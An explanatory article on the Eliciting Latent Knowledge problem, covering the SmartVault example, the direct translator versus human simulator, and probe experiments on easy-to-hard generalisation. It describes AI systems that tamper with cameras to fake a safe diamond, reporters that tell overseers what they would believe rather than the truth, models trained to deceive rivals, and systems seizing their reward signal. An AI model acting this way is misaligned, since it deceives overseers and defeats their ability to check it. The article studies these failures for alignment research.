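# Using training data to stop an AI's reporter from imitating human judgement

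## The problem: two reporters that give the same answers in training

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows when people cannot check the answer for themselves. Latent knowledge is whatever a model has worked out about the world but does not show in its ordinary outputs. The name comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research on making AI systems do what people intend. In *Eliciting latent knowledge* (December 2021), Christiano, Cotra and Xu set out the problem for ARC with one running example, then went through a series of possible solutions and looked for a way each could fail.

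The obvious approach is to collect people's answers to questions and train the model to give the same ones. The model can do this either by reporting what it knows or by working out what people would believe and reporting that. Both methods give the same answers wherever people are right. One family of remedies tries to make the model report what it knows by changing the training data: which cases people label, who labels them and what the labellers can see. The Alignment Research Center said in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a call for solutions that followed the report, that it suspected better data alone would not be enough.

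Researchers still use this framing. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), a paper on preparing language models for stricter oversight than they face in training, uses the report's names for the two kinds of model. In a 2026 post on automating alignment research, Anthropic gives eliciting latent knowledge as an example of a task that is hard to supervise, unlike tasks where an objective benchmark shows whether a fix works.

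### The SmartVault

The running example is a building called the SmartVault, which guards a diamond. It has a camera, many other sensors, and many actuators (the moving parts that can stop a thief). The actuators can be combined in too many ways for the owner to operate them, so they build an AI to do it.

The system is built around a predictor, which takes in the camera's footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show if the SmartVault carries out those actions. People watch these forecasts and judge whether the outcome looks good, and the designers train a second model to predict their judgements. The system then searches many action sequences for one whose forecast footage scores well. People don't need to understand the actions, which may be thousands of motor commands, because they can see whether the diamond is on its pedestal at the end of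 the clip.

The search selects action sequences by how good their footage looks, but footage can show a safe diamond even when the diamond is not safe. A sequence of actions might swap the diamond for a convincing fake, or interfere with the camera so that the picture stays the same whatever happens in the room. If the search finds such a sequence and its footage looks better than the footage from actually guarding the diamond, the search will pick it, even if no designer intended any deception.

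More sensors would help. Several cameras could watch one another, and a guard could visit the vault and report what he found. Christiano and colleagues think such precautions are sensible but do not want to depend on them. A capable enough system might defeat all the sensors together, and in the worst case it might disable the guard and forge his report. The owner would also have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system meant to protect it. Christiano and colleagues would rather get the missing information out of the predictor.

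### What the predictor knows, and how a reporter might tell it

Suppose a sequence of actions ends with a thief taking the diamond while a screen in front of the camera shows a picture of it. A predictor that forecasts this footage correctly must account for the screen somewhere in its computation, because once the screen is up, the footage no longer depends on what is in the room. If the predictor had missed the screen, it would have wrongly forecast an empty pedestal. This is the reason for saying that the predictor "knows" about the tampering.

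The argument covers only cases where the forecast is accurate for the right reason. If the predictor would also fail to predict the tampering, it has no knowledge of it to elicit. The argument also doesn't show that the knowledge is in a form that is easy to read. Christiano and colleagues don't formally define knowledge, but they list signs of it. One is that some feature of the predictor's computation reliably tracks the fact, and that the predictor is accurate because of this tracking.

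The designers add a reporter to get at this knowledge. The reporter is an extra part of the model that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions in ordinary language, such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" In the report's simplified picture, the predictor first works out what is happening and then turns the result into video, and the reporter shares the first stage. The designers show people footage and action sequences, ask them the same questions, and adjust the reporter until its answers match the people's answers.

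A reporter that kept answering honestly in cases people could no longer judge would solve the owner's problem. The owner could reject every action sequence for which the reporter answered "no", without knowing how the theft worked.

### The direct translator and the human simulator

Christiano and colleagues use Bayes nets to model what goes on inside the predictor and inside the person who labels the data, so that they can say exactly how a reporter could go wrong. A Bayes net is a set of variables joined by arrows, where an arrow from one variable to another means that the second depends on the first. The net gives the probability of each variable's possible values, given the values of the variables that point to it. Anyone who observes some of the variables can then calculate probabilities for the rest, which is called inference.

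The predictor fixes the action sequence, *a*, and the footage before it, *v*₁, at their known values and infers all its other variables, *z*. These may range from something as broad as whether the diamond is in the room to something as fine as the voltage on a wire. The same calculation produces the forecast of *v*₂, the footage after the actions. The human labeller has a different net, with variables *h*, and sees *a*, *v*₁ and *v*₂. The labeller infers *h* by calculating *P*_human(*h* | *v*₁, *a*, *v*₂), then answers the question from the relevant variables.

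The direct translator is a reporter that computes each of the human's variables from the predictor's variables, *h* = *f*(*z*), and answers from the result. Say the human net has a variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country", while the predictor's net has a variable for what occupies each point in space. The function searches the points for the diamond and picks the human's description that fits its location. It is clear what *f* should be in simple examples like this one, but nobody has a general method for finding it. The Center's announcement, *ARC's first technical report*, says the core difficulty is learning this kind of mapping between the AI's model and the human's.

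The human simulator ignores nearly all of *z*. It uses only what a person would see, which is the actions, the earlier footage and the predictor's forecast of the later footage. It runs the human's own inference on these and answers with what the person would conclude. It therefore fills in the human's variables with what the person would believe, whereas the direct translator fills them in with what the person ought to believe given what the predictor knows.

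The table shows how the two reporters would answer the question "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" In the last row, the predictor predicts a theft that a person watching could not detect.

| What happens in the vault | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays where it is | Diamond on the pedestal | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | Empty pedestal | No | No |
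| A thief takes it behind a faked image | Diamond on the pedestal | No | Yes |

If the training data contain only cases like the first two rows, both reporters answer every question correctly. They then have the same loss, the measure of error that training reduces, so the data don't favour either one. The third row would distinguish them only if it were labelled correctly, but a person labelling it from the footage will write "yes", which would reward the human simulator. (Wrong labels are a large enough problem to need separate treatment.) The designers want a separating example, which is a correctly labelled case where the direct translator is right and the simulator is wrong.

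If the reporter is a human simulator, the owner still has the original problem, because the search could raise its score by tampering with the camera well enough to fool a person.

### Inductive bias

When several models fit the data equally well, training still produces only one of them. Inductive bias is whatever makes training favour that model over the others. It can come from the network's design, the training procedure, or a penalty that the designers add.

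Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, illustrates the idea with curve fitting. If we fit a polynomial with many terms, *f*(*x*) = *w*₀ + *w*₁*x* + … + *w*_J *x*^J, to a few points that lie on a straight line, many choices of the coefficients give curves that pass exactly through the points, and most of these curves swing wildly in between. If we then add a penalty to the loss, Σ γ^j *w*_j² with γ greater than 1, which penalizes the higher terms more than the lower ones, training will settle on the straight line. The polynomial can still produce the wild curves, and they fit the points just as well, but they have a larger penalty.

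Both reporters fit the training data, and it is not obvious which is simpler. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible at first sight that training would produce the direct translator. The predictor already represents what is happening, so a translator needs only a kind of dictionary from the predictor's variables to the human's, while a simulator has to contain an entire model of how a person reasons. But the dictionary may have to grow with the predictor, and a simulator needs to be only as complicated as the human's net, however large the predictor becomes. If the predictor represented a room purely in terms of atoms or physical fields, even counting the people in it would take a long chain of definitions, and at some point imitating a person would become simpler. They admit that this case is not very realistic, but it shows that a general preference for simple models could favour either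 reporter, depending on how the predictor represents the world.

The report sets aside some bad reporters as too contrived to worry about, such as one that answers correctly except in 2022, when it says "banana". Ordinary methods for keeping models simple would probably exclude it. The human simulator is a more serious candidate because it follows a single rule that accounts for every label.

### The builder and the breaker

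Christiano and colleagues test proposals by playing a game between two roles, which one researcher can fill alone. A builder proposes a training strategy. A breaker describes a possible situation, including how the predictor works inside and how the human labellers think. The builder says which reporter the strategy ought to produce in that situation, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that it might produce instead. The builder can then object that the breaker's story contradicts itself, or that training would not produce that reporter. The breaker needs a new story if the objection succeeds; otherwise, the builder needs a new strategy. In the SmartVault example, the builder proposes training on questions that people can answer with confidence. The breaker replies with a situation in which the predictor and the labellers each reason with a different Bayes net, and the strategy might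 produce a human simulator.

In a valid counterexample, the model gives a plainly false answer to a question it can interpret, even though it has the correct answer internally. One example is a reporter that says the diamond is in the room after a thief has swapped it for a fake, provided the predictor's forecast included the swap. Replacing the diamond's atoms one at a time over many years would be a poor counterexample, because people could argue about whether anyone had stolen it. The builder's strategy may use only a little more computation than training the system without a reporter, because otherwise developers would be tempted to leave the reporter out.

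A counterexample does not have to be likely. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that no real neural network is a tidy Bayes net, but they argue that a network might reason in something like this way some of the time, and that it would be odd for a good strategy to work on messy predictors and fail on a neat one. They also focus on the worst case because a method that relies on people catching the system out could stop working soon after the system overtakes them, with little warning and little time to find another.

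A successful counterexample shows that the designers could carry out a strategy perfectly and still end up with a reporter that gives false answers. The method cannot measure how often this would happen. The Alignment Research Center says such situations "may or may not come up in practice". Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50 per cent, so he did not take the failures of the strategies tried so far as proof that the problem could not be solved.

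A breaker's story describes a possible failure, but readers easily mistake it for a forecast. *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, an essay on the method, traces this mistake in a related debate about whether AI systems trained on rewards will seize control of the reward signal. The essay argues that rewards cannot rule out a system that wants the signal itself, which is a weaker claim than saying that such a system will appear. It applies the same reasoning to the human simulator, because feedback that fits the lesson the trainers intended will also fit an exact model of how they give feedback. The essay adds that the game does not have to be about the worst case. A builder can instead claim that a strategy will probably work, and then has to argue that the breaker's story is improbable.

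One commenter on the essay thought that its method does harm in practice. He argued that researchers who keep giving way to speculative dangers abandon simple approaches too early and end up considering only a small set of contorted solutions. What a network learns from a given kind of feedback depends on its inductive biases, and experiments on present-day models could narrow that question considerably. The essay's author replied that a builder is free to present such evidence, but conceded that people may be inclined to treat a counterexample as decisive. The two seem to largely agree on the narrower point that, if both reporters fit the labels, it takes evidence about how networks generalise to say which one training is likely to produce.

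## Labelling only the cases people are sure about

The simplest way to train a reporter is to ask people only the questions they can answer with confidence. Christiano and colleagues use this as their baseline strategy. In their example, a weak AI runs the SmartVault while the designers collect training data, and its plans are simple enough for people to follow from the footage and the list of actions. The weak AI sometimes tries to tamper with a sensor, but so clumsily that anyone watching can see it, which gives the reporter some correctly labelled examples of tampering. The designers train the reporter on these cases and hope that it will still answer honestly when a stronger AI runs the vault and nobody watching can tell what has happened.

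Only the reporter's labels have to come from easy cases. The predictor may need to train on increasingly sophisticated plans, because otherwise it might not forecast the stronger AI's plans correctly.

### Christiano's posts of 2021

Christiano had written about this strategy in several blog posts earlier that year. In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, he imagines an AI that learns to make money for its owner and to answer the owner's questions, such as why Alice has just wired $1,000 into the owner's account. The training answers cover only questions people can answer reliably. The owner wants the AI to share whatever information it uses to make money. If it bought a stock because it expects a merger, it should say so, and if it expects the merger because the companies' executives have been in talks for a month, it should mention that too.

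The post calls a model that does this the intended policy. The alternative is the instrumental policy, which gives good answers only as a means to a low loss. The human simulator is one example, but the term is broader. If the designers stopped rewarding agreement with people's answers and chose another measure of success, a model might still learn to produce whatever scored well on that measure. Its answers would then go wrong wherever people could not tell good answers from bad ones.

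Shortly before, in *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (ML is machine learning), Christiano had given two reasons why training might favour a model that predicts people's answers over one that answers honestly. The first is that predicting people's answers fits the labels even when the people are mistaken. The second is that it may require less new learning. A system that can forecast whether Alice will take the train home tonight already contains a model of people, which an added part that predicts the labeller's answer can use. An added part that answers honestly has to learn how all of ordinary language maps onto the system's model of the world.

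By December, Christiano and colleagues had set aside the reporter's reuse of the predictor's model of the labeller. A reporter could also build its own model of the labeller from scratch, so a method that only prevented this reuse would not solve the problem.

The argument for this strategy is that a reporter may naturally learn to answer honestly, since the predictor has already computed where the diamond is. If training on obvious thefts teaches the reporter to read that location from the predictor, it will also answer correctly when a faked image hides a theft.

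After seven years of conversations with machine-learning researchers, Christiano had the impression that a large fraction of the optimists expected to find some way to make capable models generalise like this. Many alignment researchers doubted the whole project. Christiano had mostly avoided the strategy himself because he feared it would produce the instrumental policy, but he wanted to find the simplest case in which it fails before concluding that the problem is hard.

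### What the filter removes

The two reporters disagree where people would be wrong or unsure about something the predictor has determined. The baseline keeps all such cases out of the training data. People do not label the cases they are unsure about, and the weak AI cannot produce the ones that would fool them. Filtering by confidence alone would not be enough, because a labeller fooled by a convincing fake feels sure of the wrong answer.

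Suppose the weak AI produces 10,000 obvious cases, and a stronger AI produces another 1,000 in which a thief takes the diamond but the camera still shows a perfect picture of it. The table shows how many of each reporter's answers would differ from the labels if the designers trained on different combinations of these cases.

| Training data | Direct translator's errors | Human simulator's errors |
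|---|---|---|
| 10,000 obvious cases | 0 | 0 |
| The same, plus 1,000 hidden thefts that people label from the footage | 1,000 | 0 |
| The same, plus 1,000 hidden thefts with correct labels | 0 | 1,000 |

The filter protects the translator from wrong labels. If people labelled the hidden thefts from the footage, all 1,000 labels would be wrong, and training would push the reporter towards the simulator. But with those cases left out, the translator and the simulator fit the labels equally well. The designers would need examples that separate the two, and they have no way to get them under the baseline.

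Collecting more data of the same kind does not distinguish the two reporters, since both would also make no errors on ten million obvious cases. The usual check on a trained model is to test it on examples held back from training, but both reporters would get all of those right too if the examples were obvious. The designers would find out which reporter they had only when the stronger AI took over. On the 1,000 hidden thefts, the translator would make no errors and the simulator would be wrong every time.

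Bayes' rule expresses the same point in terms of probability. Let *T* be the hypothesis that training produces the translator, *S* the hypothesis that it produces the simulator, and *D* the labels on the obvious cases. Then

*P*(*T* | *D*) / *P*(*S* | *D*) = [*P*(*D* | *T*) / *P*(*D* | *S*)] × [*P*(*T*) / *P*(*S*)].

Both reporters predict every label in *D*, so the first ratio on the right is 1. Training on *D* therefore doesn't change the odds, which depend on inductive bias.

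Christiano put illustrative numbers on these odds in *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*. Suppose the system's model of the world takes a trillion bits to specify. The part that predicts the labeller's answers takes another 1,000 bits, and the part that answers honestly takes another 10,000. If each extra bit halves a model's prior probability, the simulator starts with an advantage of 2⁹⁰⁰⁰ to 1, and no number of obvious cases will reduce it.

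He proposed a way to remove this handicap by using the obvious cases differently. The idea is to train one network that contains both answering parts:

1. Specify both answering parts and half of the world model, leaving out the facts about how people answer questions. This costs *N*/2 + 11,000 bits.
2. Fill in the rest of the world model, but accept only versions in which the two parts agree on the obvious cases.

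The agreement condition is very restrictive because the honest part already fixes how to use language correctly, and on Christiano's assumptions only about one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible models of people would use it the same way. The condition therefore supplies 10,000 bits that the designers would otherwise have had to specify, and the second step takes *N*/2 − 10,000 bits. The total is *N* + 1,000 bits, the same as for the simulator by itself.

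Even if all this worked, it would only make the network as likely to answer honestly as to simulate a human's answers. The network would contain an honest part and a simulating part that agree on every training case, and the designers would still have to make it answer from the honest one. Christiano called the learning problem "massively underspecified" even after this step. He thought it fairly unlikely that the details of the proposal would survive. *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, a follow-up he worked on with a colleague, identified numerous problems with the proposal and patches for some of them.

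### The objection from ordinary underdetermination

One objection is that this problem is not specific to reporters, since any finite set of examples fits more than one rule. Photographs labelled "cat" or "not cat" fit the rule the designers intended, but they also fit a rule that gives the same answers for every photograph in the set and different answers for photographs taken after some later date. Image classifiers work despite this ambiguity. If machine learning usually copes with it, a tie between two reporters may be no cause for alarm.

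Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a blog post for general readers, gives examples of such rules. An AI that learns from examples not to kill people might instead learn not to kill people unless they have purple hair, or not to kill people except on 18 May 2025. Both rules could fit every example, but in practice nobody expects an AI to learn them, because they are more complicated than the plain rule and no more accurate.

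Christiano and colleagues accept this much of the objection in the footnote setting aside the reporter that outputs "banana" in 2022. They acknowledge that any hope of generalization depends either on regularization or on some assumption about the kind of model that training tends to find. Regularization methods discourage needlessly complicated models. Two examples are early stopping, which ends training before the model has fitted every detail of the data, and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training.

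The banana reporter follows the correct rule with one exception, so a single labelled case from 2022 would be enough to refute it, just as a few examples with purple-haired people would refute the rule about hair. The human simulator has no such exception for a labelled case to expose, because it judges cases the same way as the people who labelled them.

*Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, a 2021 follow-up to Christiano's proposal, makes this last point precise by writing down how an idealised person answers a question *q* after observing *ω*:

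HumanAnswer(*q*, *ω*) = Answer(*q*, *P*(*s* | *O*(*s*) = *ω*)).

Here *s* is a possible course of events and *O*(*s*) is what the person would observe if it happened. The person works out how probable each course of events is, given the observations, and the function Answer turns those probabilities into words. For example, if someone asks whether there is a cat in the room, the person might reply that there was one until recently but that it has probably just left. If the labellers reason like this, the training labels are the values of HumanAnswer on the chosen cases. A human simulator computes HumanAnswer too, while a direct translator computes a different function that has the same values wherever the observations are good enough.

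For this reason, more examples from the same labellers cannot refute the simulator as they can other rules. Astral Codex Ten suggests that a model trained on questions about broken mirrors and electrical sockets might learn to give the top-voted answer from the website Quora. The labellers could expose this rule by finding a question that they answer correctly and Quora's voters get wrong. They cannot expose a model of their own beliefs in this way, because they cannot sincerely label an answer as true if they think it is false.

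A cat classifier has the same ambiguity. People label the photographs by looking at them, so the classifier may well be learning what people would call a cat. This seldom matters, because people recognise cats reliably and mostly use the classifier on photographs they could have judged themselves. The owner of the SmartVault, however, needs the reporter for cases in which people's judgement fails.

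The objection is right that a tie in training does not predict a failure. Christiano and colleagues reject the baseline only as a worst-case solution. They acknowledge that it might work in practice, and that many people optimistic about AI alignment seem to be counting on something like it.

### Testing whether honesty carries over

Some of this disagreement can be tested experimentally. In *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*, another of the 2021 posts, Christiano proposed a test on a language model that can predict both English and French text but was not trained on a large set of translations. The model must know a good deal about what French sentences mean, because it uses this knowledge to predict the next word. The experimenters divide this knowledge into categories such as grammar, word meanings, and tone. They train the model to answer questions in English about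 the grammar and word meanings of French text, as if they had no way of judging tone. Then they ask it about tone and have bilingual speakers check the answers.

A model might fail an ordinary test of generalisation because it does not understand the new material. Here the model already uses tone to make predictions, so a failure would suggest that it had not learned to report information it already has. Christiano wanted only three to five categories, although models usually generalise better from a thousand. He thought the real problem would involve a few large jumps, from questions people can answer quickly to ones that need careful thought, then to ones that need very thorough analysis, and finally to ones people never get right.

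Christiano guessed that training on two categories would not be enough to produce honest answers in the third. He thought success much more likely if the experimenters also rewarded plausible answers about tone. Someone who cannot judge the tone of a French sentence can still see that "*en colère* means 'angry'" does not answer the question of whether its author is angry or sad. Rewarding plausibility would exclude models that give nonsensical answers about tone, and leave those whose answers are either true or convincingly made up. It would not by itself exclude a human simulator, because its answers always seem plausible to people. He put the chance of a strong positive result at perhaps 50 per cent.

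He did not expect models like GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, to fail by telling people what they wanted to hear, because he thought they would run into more mundane problems first. If they generalised well, he would conclude that the instrumental policy was the main remaining reason for pessimism. If they generalised badly, researchers would have ordinary failures to study. The test uses subjects that the model already understands, so he was sceptical of anyone who accepted a bad result and still expected future models to do better merely because they would be more intelligent.

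Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) have since tested related methods on models that make statements they believe to be false. In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, they found that fine-tuning on general anti-deception data was among the most effective.

Christiano's main doubt about his test was that a model's original training text contains many honest answers to questions about French and few convincing false ones. The model might therefore answer honestly because it had seen people do so, which would not help with questions that nobody can answer. To avoid this, he suggested training a model to play a game such as StarCraft and explain to people what is happening, without letting it read anything about the game.

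## Experiments that train on easy questions and test on hard ones

Since 2023, researchers have tried versions of the baseline on language models, mostly with a probe as the reporter. A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text, and scores how likely each statement is to be true. Researchers usually grade probes by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means the probe ranks every false statement above every true one.

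Researchers can grade a probe on hard questions only if they know the answers, so these experiments can show whether truthful reporting carries over from easy questions to ones that experts can check, but not whether it carries over to ones that nobody can check. They also provide little evidence about the human simulator unless a simulator could have done well in training and badly in the test.

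### Quirky language models

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) made models that give wrong answers in some contexts to questions they answer correctly in others. They fine-tuned each model (trained it further on a narrow set of examples) to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a particular kind of mistake when it contained the name Bob. In the addition task, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so when the prompt contains his name, the model calls 21 + 34 = 65 true and 21 + 34 = 55 false. In another task, Bob thinks a city is in the Northern Hemisphere if it lies east of Greenwich. They fine-tuned eight base models, with between 410 million and 12 billion parameters, separately on each of twelve such tasks, producing 96 quirky models.

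Each task had its own measure of difficulty, such as the size of the smaller number in a sum. Mallen and colleagues called the easiest quarter of the examples easy and the hardest quarter hard. In their main test, they trained probes on Alice's easy questions and applied them to Bob's hard ones. The questions became harder and the model's own answers became unreliable at the same time. They measured how much of the performance gap each probe recovered:

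PGR = (AUROC_probe − AUROC_floor) / (AUROC_ceiling − AUROC_floor).

The floor is the score of a probe trained to predict Bob's answers in Bob's contexts, and the ceiling is the score of a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's contexts. On the hard questions, the floor averaged 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87. The best type of probe scored 0.79, closing about 75 per cent of the gap. When the researchers changed only the name and kept the difficulty the same, the best type closed 89 per cent of the gap.

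| Type of probe | Training questions | Gap recovered on Bob's hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | Alice's easy questions | 75% |
| Difference in means | Alice's easy questions | 69% |
| Contrast-Consistent Search | Alice's easy questions | 54% |
| Contrast-Consistent Search | All questions | 15% |

Logistic regression finds the weights that best separate the labelled examples. Here the examples are contrast pairs, each made up of two copies of a question followed by opposite answers. The difference-in-means probe uses the line from the average activation for false statements to the average for true ones. Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) uses labels only to decide which end of its scale means "true". This lets it learn from hard questions nobody has labelled, but adding those questions made it much worse in this experiment.

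The training data did not determine what the probes would learn, as Mallen and colleagues point out. When Alice's name is in the prompt, the correct answer is also the answer the model is about to give, so a probe could fit the labels by reading either one. Probes on the middle layers of the network mostly still gave correct answers in Bob's contexts, while probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's output. The researchers therefore used the earliest layer where a probe did nearly as well on its training task as at the best layer. This rule requires no labelled hard questions, but they proposed it after seeing that middle layers generalised better.

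*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) isolates the same ambiguity in a small game. The prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and reverse for a rival. On ally trials, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so training a probe to find one is the same calculation as training it to find the other. On rival trials, the two labels are opposites, so a probe's AUROCs for the truth and for the prescribed answer must add up to 1.

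In one model trained by reward to deceive rivals, a probe trained on ally trials scored 0.006 for the truth on rival trials. The truth could still be read from the model, because a probe trained on correctly labelled trials of both kinds scored 1.000. In two other models, which gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, probes trained only on ally trials scored 0.815 and 0.969. The same labels therefore gave nearly opposite results in different models. However, the game is very simple, and the probe trained on both kinds of trial had about twice as many training examples and may only have read a copy of the bit from the prompt.

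In both experiments, the alternative to reporting the truth was reporting the model's own output, not simulating a human. Bob resembles a mistaken person, but he makes his addition error on easy sums as well as hard ones, so a probe that copied him would not have fit Alice's labels. A closer imitation of the human simulator would need a character who is right about easy questions and wrong about hard ones.

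### Fine-tuning on easy questions

Other researchers fine-tune the whole model on easy questions and test how well it answers hard ones. Two 2024 papers made this look promising. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on easy data often did about as well on hard problems in the same subject as models fine-tuned on hard data. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun and colleagues found that reward models, which score other models' answers, could generalise from easy problems to harder ones even though models trained to produce the answers did not always generalise.

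Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, review both results and suspect that they overestimate this kind of generalisation. Earlier studies often judged difficulty by human standards, such as school grade, and split the questions into only two or three levels. Kordi and colleagues instead took the recorded answers of thousands of language models and treated the models like students sitting an exam. In their statistical model, the probability that model *j* answers question *i* correctly is

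*P* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_j − β_i)),

where θ_j is the model's ability and β_i is the question's difficulty. A model has an even chance on a question whose difficulty equals its ability. The researchers sorted the questions in each of six benchmarks into ten groups by difficulty, fine-tuned models on one group at a time, and tested them on the other nine.

Training mostly helped on questions similar in difficulty to the training questions. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, a model trained on the easiest group improved on neighbouring groups, but its performance deteriorated quickly from the middle of the difficulty range upwards. Across the benchmarks, models sometimes did worse than before fine-tuning when the training and test questions differed greatly in difficulty.

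The training method may explain some of the disagreement. Kordi and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce given answers. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports experiments that used several methods to train models on small instances of graph problems, then tested them on larger, harder ones. Every method except plain supervised fine-tuning helped on the harder instances.

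The hardest groups in this experiment are questions that most language models get wrong, so a model may fail on them because it has no latent knowledge to report. The poor results therefore don't directly show that the baseline failed. Kordi and colleagues found that difficulty for models had little to do with most human measures of difficulty, so these questions are not necessarily the ones people find hardest.

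The good results have a different limitation. Benchmark answers come from people who could work them out, and a model that imitated a competent person would get full marks. A simulator of a less able person would fail on the hard questions, but these experiments were not designed to detect one. (Researchers have also trained strong models on the mistakes of weaker supervisors, which is a problem of wrong labels.)

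### Probes on questions that take more steps

A probe can fail on hard questions even when the model has the answer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) wrote statements about city locations that took more and more steps to check. The simplest had the form "The city of Paris is in France." Harder ones stated how many cities in a list were in a particular country.

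On an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama, Meta's family of openly available models, probes trained on the simplest statements transferred well to negated statements and to pairs of joined facts, provided they read activations from a suitable layer. They did much worse when the model had to count. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82, so the model's activations contained a usable signal about the longer lists that the first probe missed. The longer statements also differed in other ways, including their length, so the number of steps may not fully explain the gap.

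Such probes still work after some changes of form. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes trained on simple factual statements also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or", though less well on those joined by "or" in several subjects. But an early-layer probe can depend so heavily on wording that a single word reverses its output. Poulis and colleagues found that in one band of early layers, the probe trained on plain statements scored close to 0 on negated ones because it consistently classified true statements as false.

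Anyone who knew some geography could check the statements in these tests, so there was no competing human belief for the reporter to learn instead of the truth. The results show that a reporter can learn to report the truth about one kind of question and still fail on another without imitating anyone. Christiano expected researchers to meet this more ordinary kind of failure first.

### Features more salient than truth

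In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual datasets make both easy-to-hard training and label-free methods look better than they are. Truth is often the most prominent feature in these datasets, true and false examples are equally common, and every question has an answer the model can give. For each property, they built datasets that lack it.

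The setup closely resembles the baseline. The experimenter has hard examples without labels, much easier examples with labels, and a pretrained language model that has not been further trained as an assistant. The easy-to-hard probe learns from labelled examples of which of two numbers is larger. CCS and a related method, principal component analysis (PCA), learn from the unlabelled hard examples. Other methods ask the model for an answer, in one case after showing it example questions labelled with its own earlier guesses. Probes trained on the correct answers to the hard examples show how well a probe could do.

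The first challenge is a dataset in which some other feature is more salient to the model than truth. Canavan and colleagues took grade-school maths problems from the GSM8K benchmark and showed the model two solutions to each, one right and one wrong. They added a sentence in which a professor gives the answer from one of the solutions, chosen at random. The professor is right half the time, so his opinion doesn't help identify the correct solution.

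Accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points for most methods. Adding extra punctuation to one of the solutions had a smaller effect, usually changing accuracy by less than 5 points, and rewriting one in a different tense usually changed it by less than 2.

It is easy to see from the loss function why CCS has no defence against the professor. Let *p*⁺ be the probability the probe assigns to a claim with "True" written after it, and *p*⁻ the probability with "False" written after it. CCS minimises

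[*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)².

The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to 1, and the second requires one of them to be close to 0. If the claim is correct but the professor disagrees with it, a probe that reads the truth gives *p*⁺ = 1 and *p*⁻ = 0, while a probe that reads his opinion gives *p*⁺ = 0 and *p*⁻ = 1. Both have a loss of 0, so the loss gives no reason to prefer one over the other. PCA doesn't either, because it picks the direction along which the pairs of activations differ most, whatever that direction represents.

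These methods therefore have an inductive bias towards salience, favouring whichever feature is most prominent in the model's activations. A more natural example comes from an experiment with political statements, each of which had two unrelated labels, one for factual correctness and one for political leaning. When the question in the prompt was whether a statement was left-wing, every method's answers agreed more with political leaning than with factual correctness. When the question was whether the statement was correct, this was still true of every method except ensembles of PCA probes, which combine many probes into one.

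The same thing happened with comments from a news site. For nearly every method, answers about whether a comment was sexually explicit matched the toxicity labels at least about as well as the explicitness labels. Canavan and colleagues infer which feature is more salient from results like these and do not measure salience separately. Until someone does, the claim that the methods follow the most salient feature partly restates these results.

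Of the three datasets, only the one with the professor comes close to testing for a human simulator. People agree about which of two numbers is larger, so a probe that reports what the professor would say could fit the easy training examples as well as one that reports the truth. The two probes would then give different answers on the maths problems. But the professor was not the labeller, and a careful person could work out the sums and ignore him. The experiment therefore tests whether a method picks up somebody's stated opinion, which is simpler than reconstructing what a labeller would conclude from the evidence. The other two datasets use political leaning and toxicity, which are not anyone's beliefs about the answer, so they test only whether a method picks up an irrelevant feature instead of the intended one.

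### Lopsided training sets and questions without answers

The second challenge is a training set with too few examples of one kind. This would be normal in practice, since most of a system's actions are likely to be harmless and the designers may not know which ones are harmful. Canavan and colleagues tested this challenge on sequences of ten computer commands. In the safe sequences an AI carried out an ordinary task, and in the malicious ones it also downloaded and ran dummy malware.

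When 99 or 100 per cent of the training sequences were safe, no method that learned from those sequences exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. The easy-to-hard probe did better because it did not train on them. It scored 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, despite being trained only on comparing numbers. On the 8-billion-parameter version it scored 0.67, while CCS reached 0.75 with a balanced training set.

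These figures need some caution because a method could partly tell safe sequences from malicious ones by who wrote them. A weaker model had written at least one command in 58 per cent of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones. A similar test used maths solutions. Compared with training on a set where half the solutions were right, CCS and PCA unexpectedly did about as well or better when every training solution was wrong, and significantly worse when every one was right.

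The third challenge is a question that has no definite answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political claims such as opinions about the right to bear arms. A good method would give correct solutions high scores, incorrect ones low scores, and political opinions something in between. To measure this, they calculated how much of the spread in the combined scores came from the maths:

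relative confidence = ½ Var(*G*) / Var(*X*),

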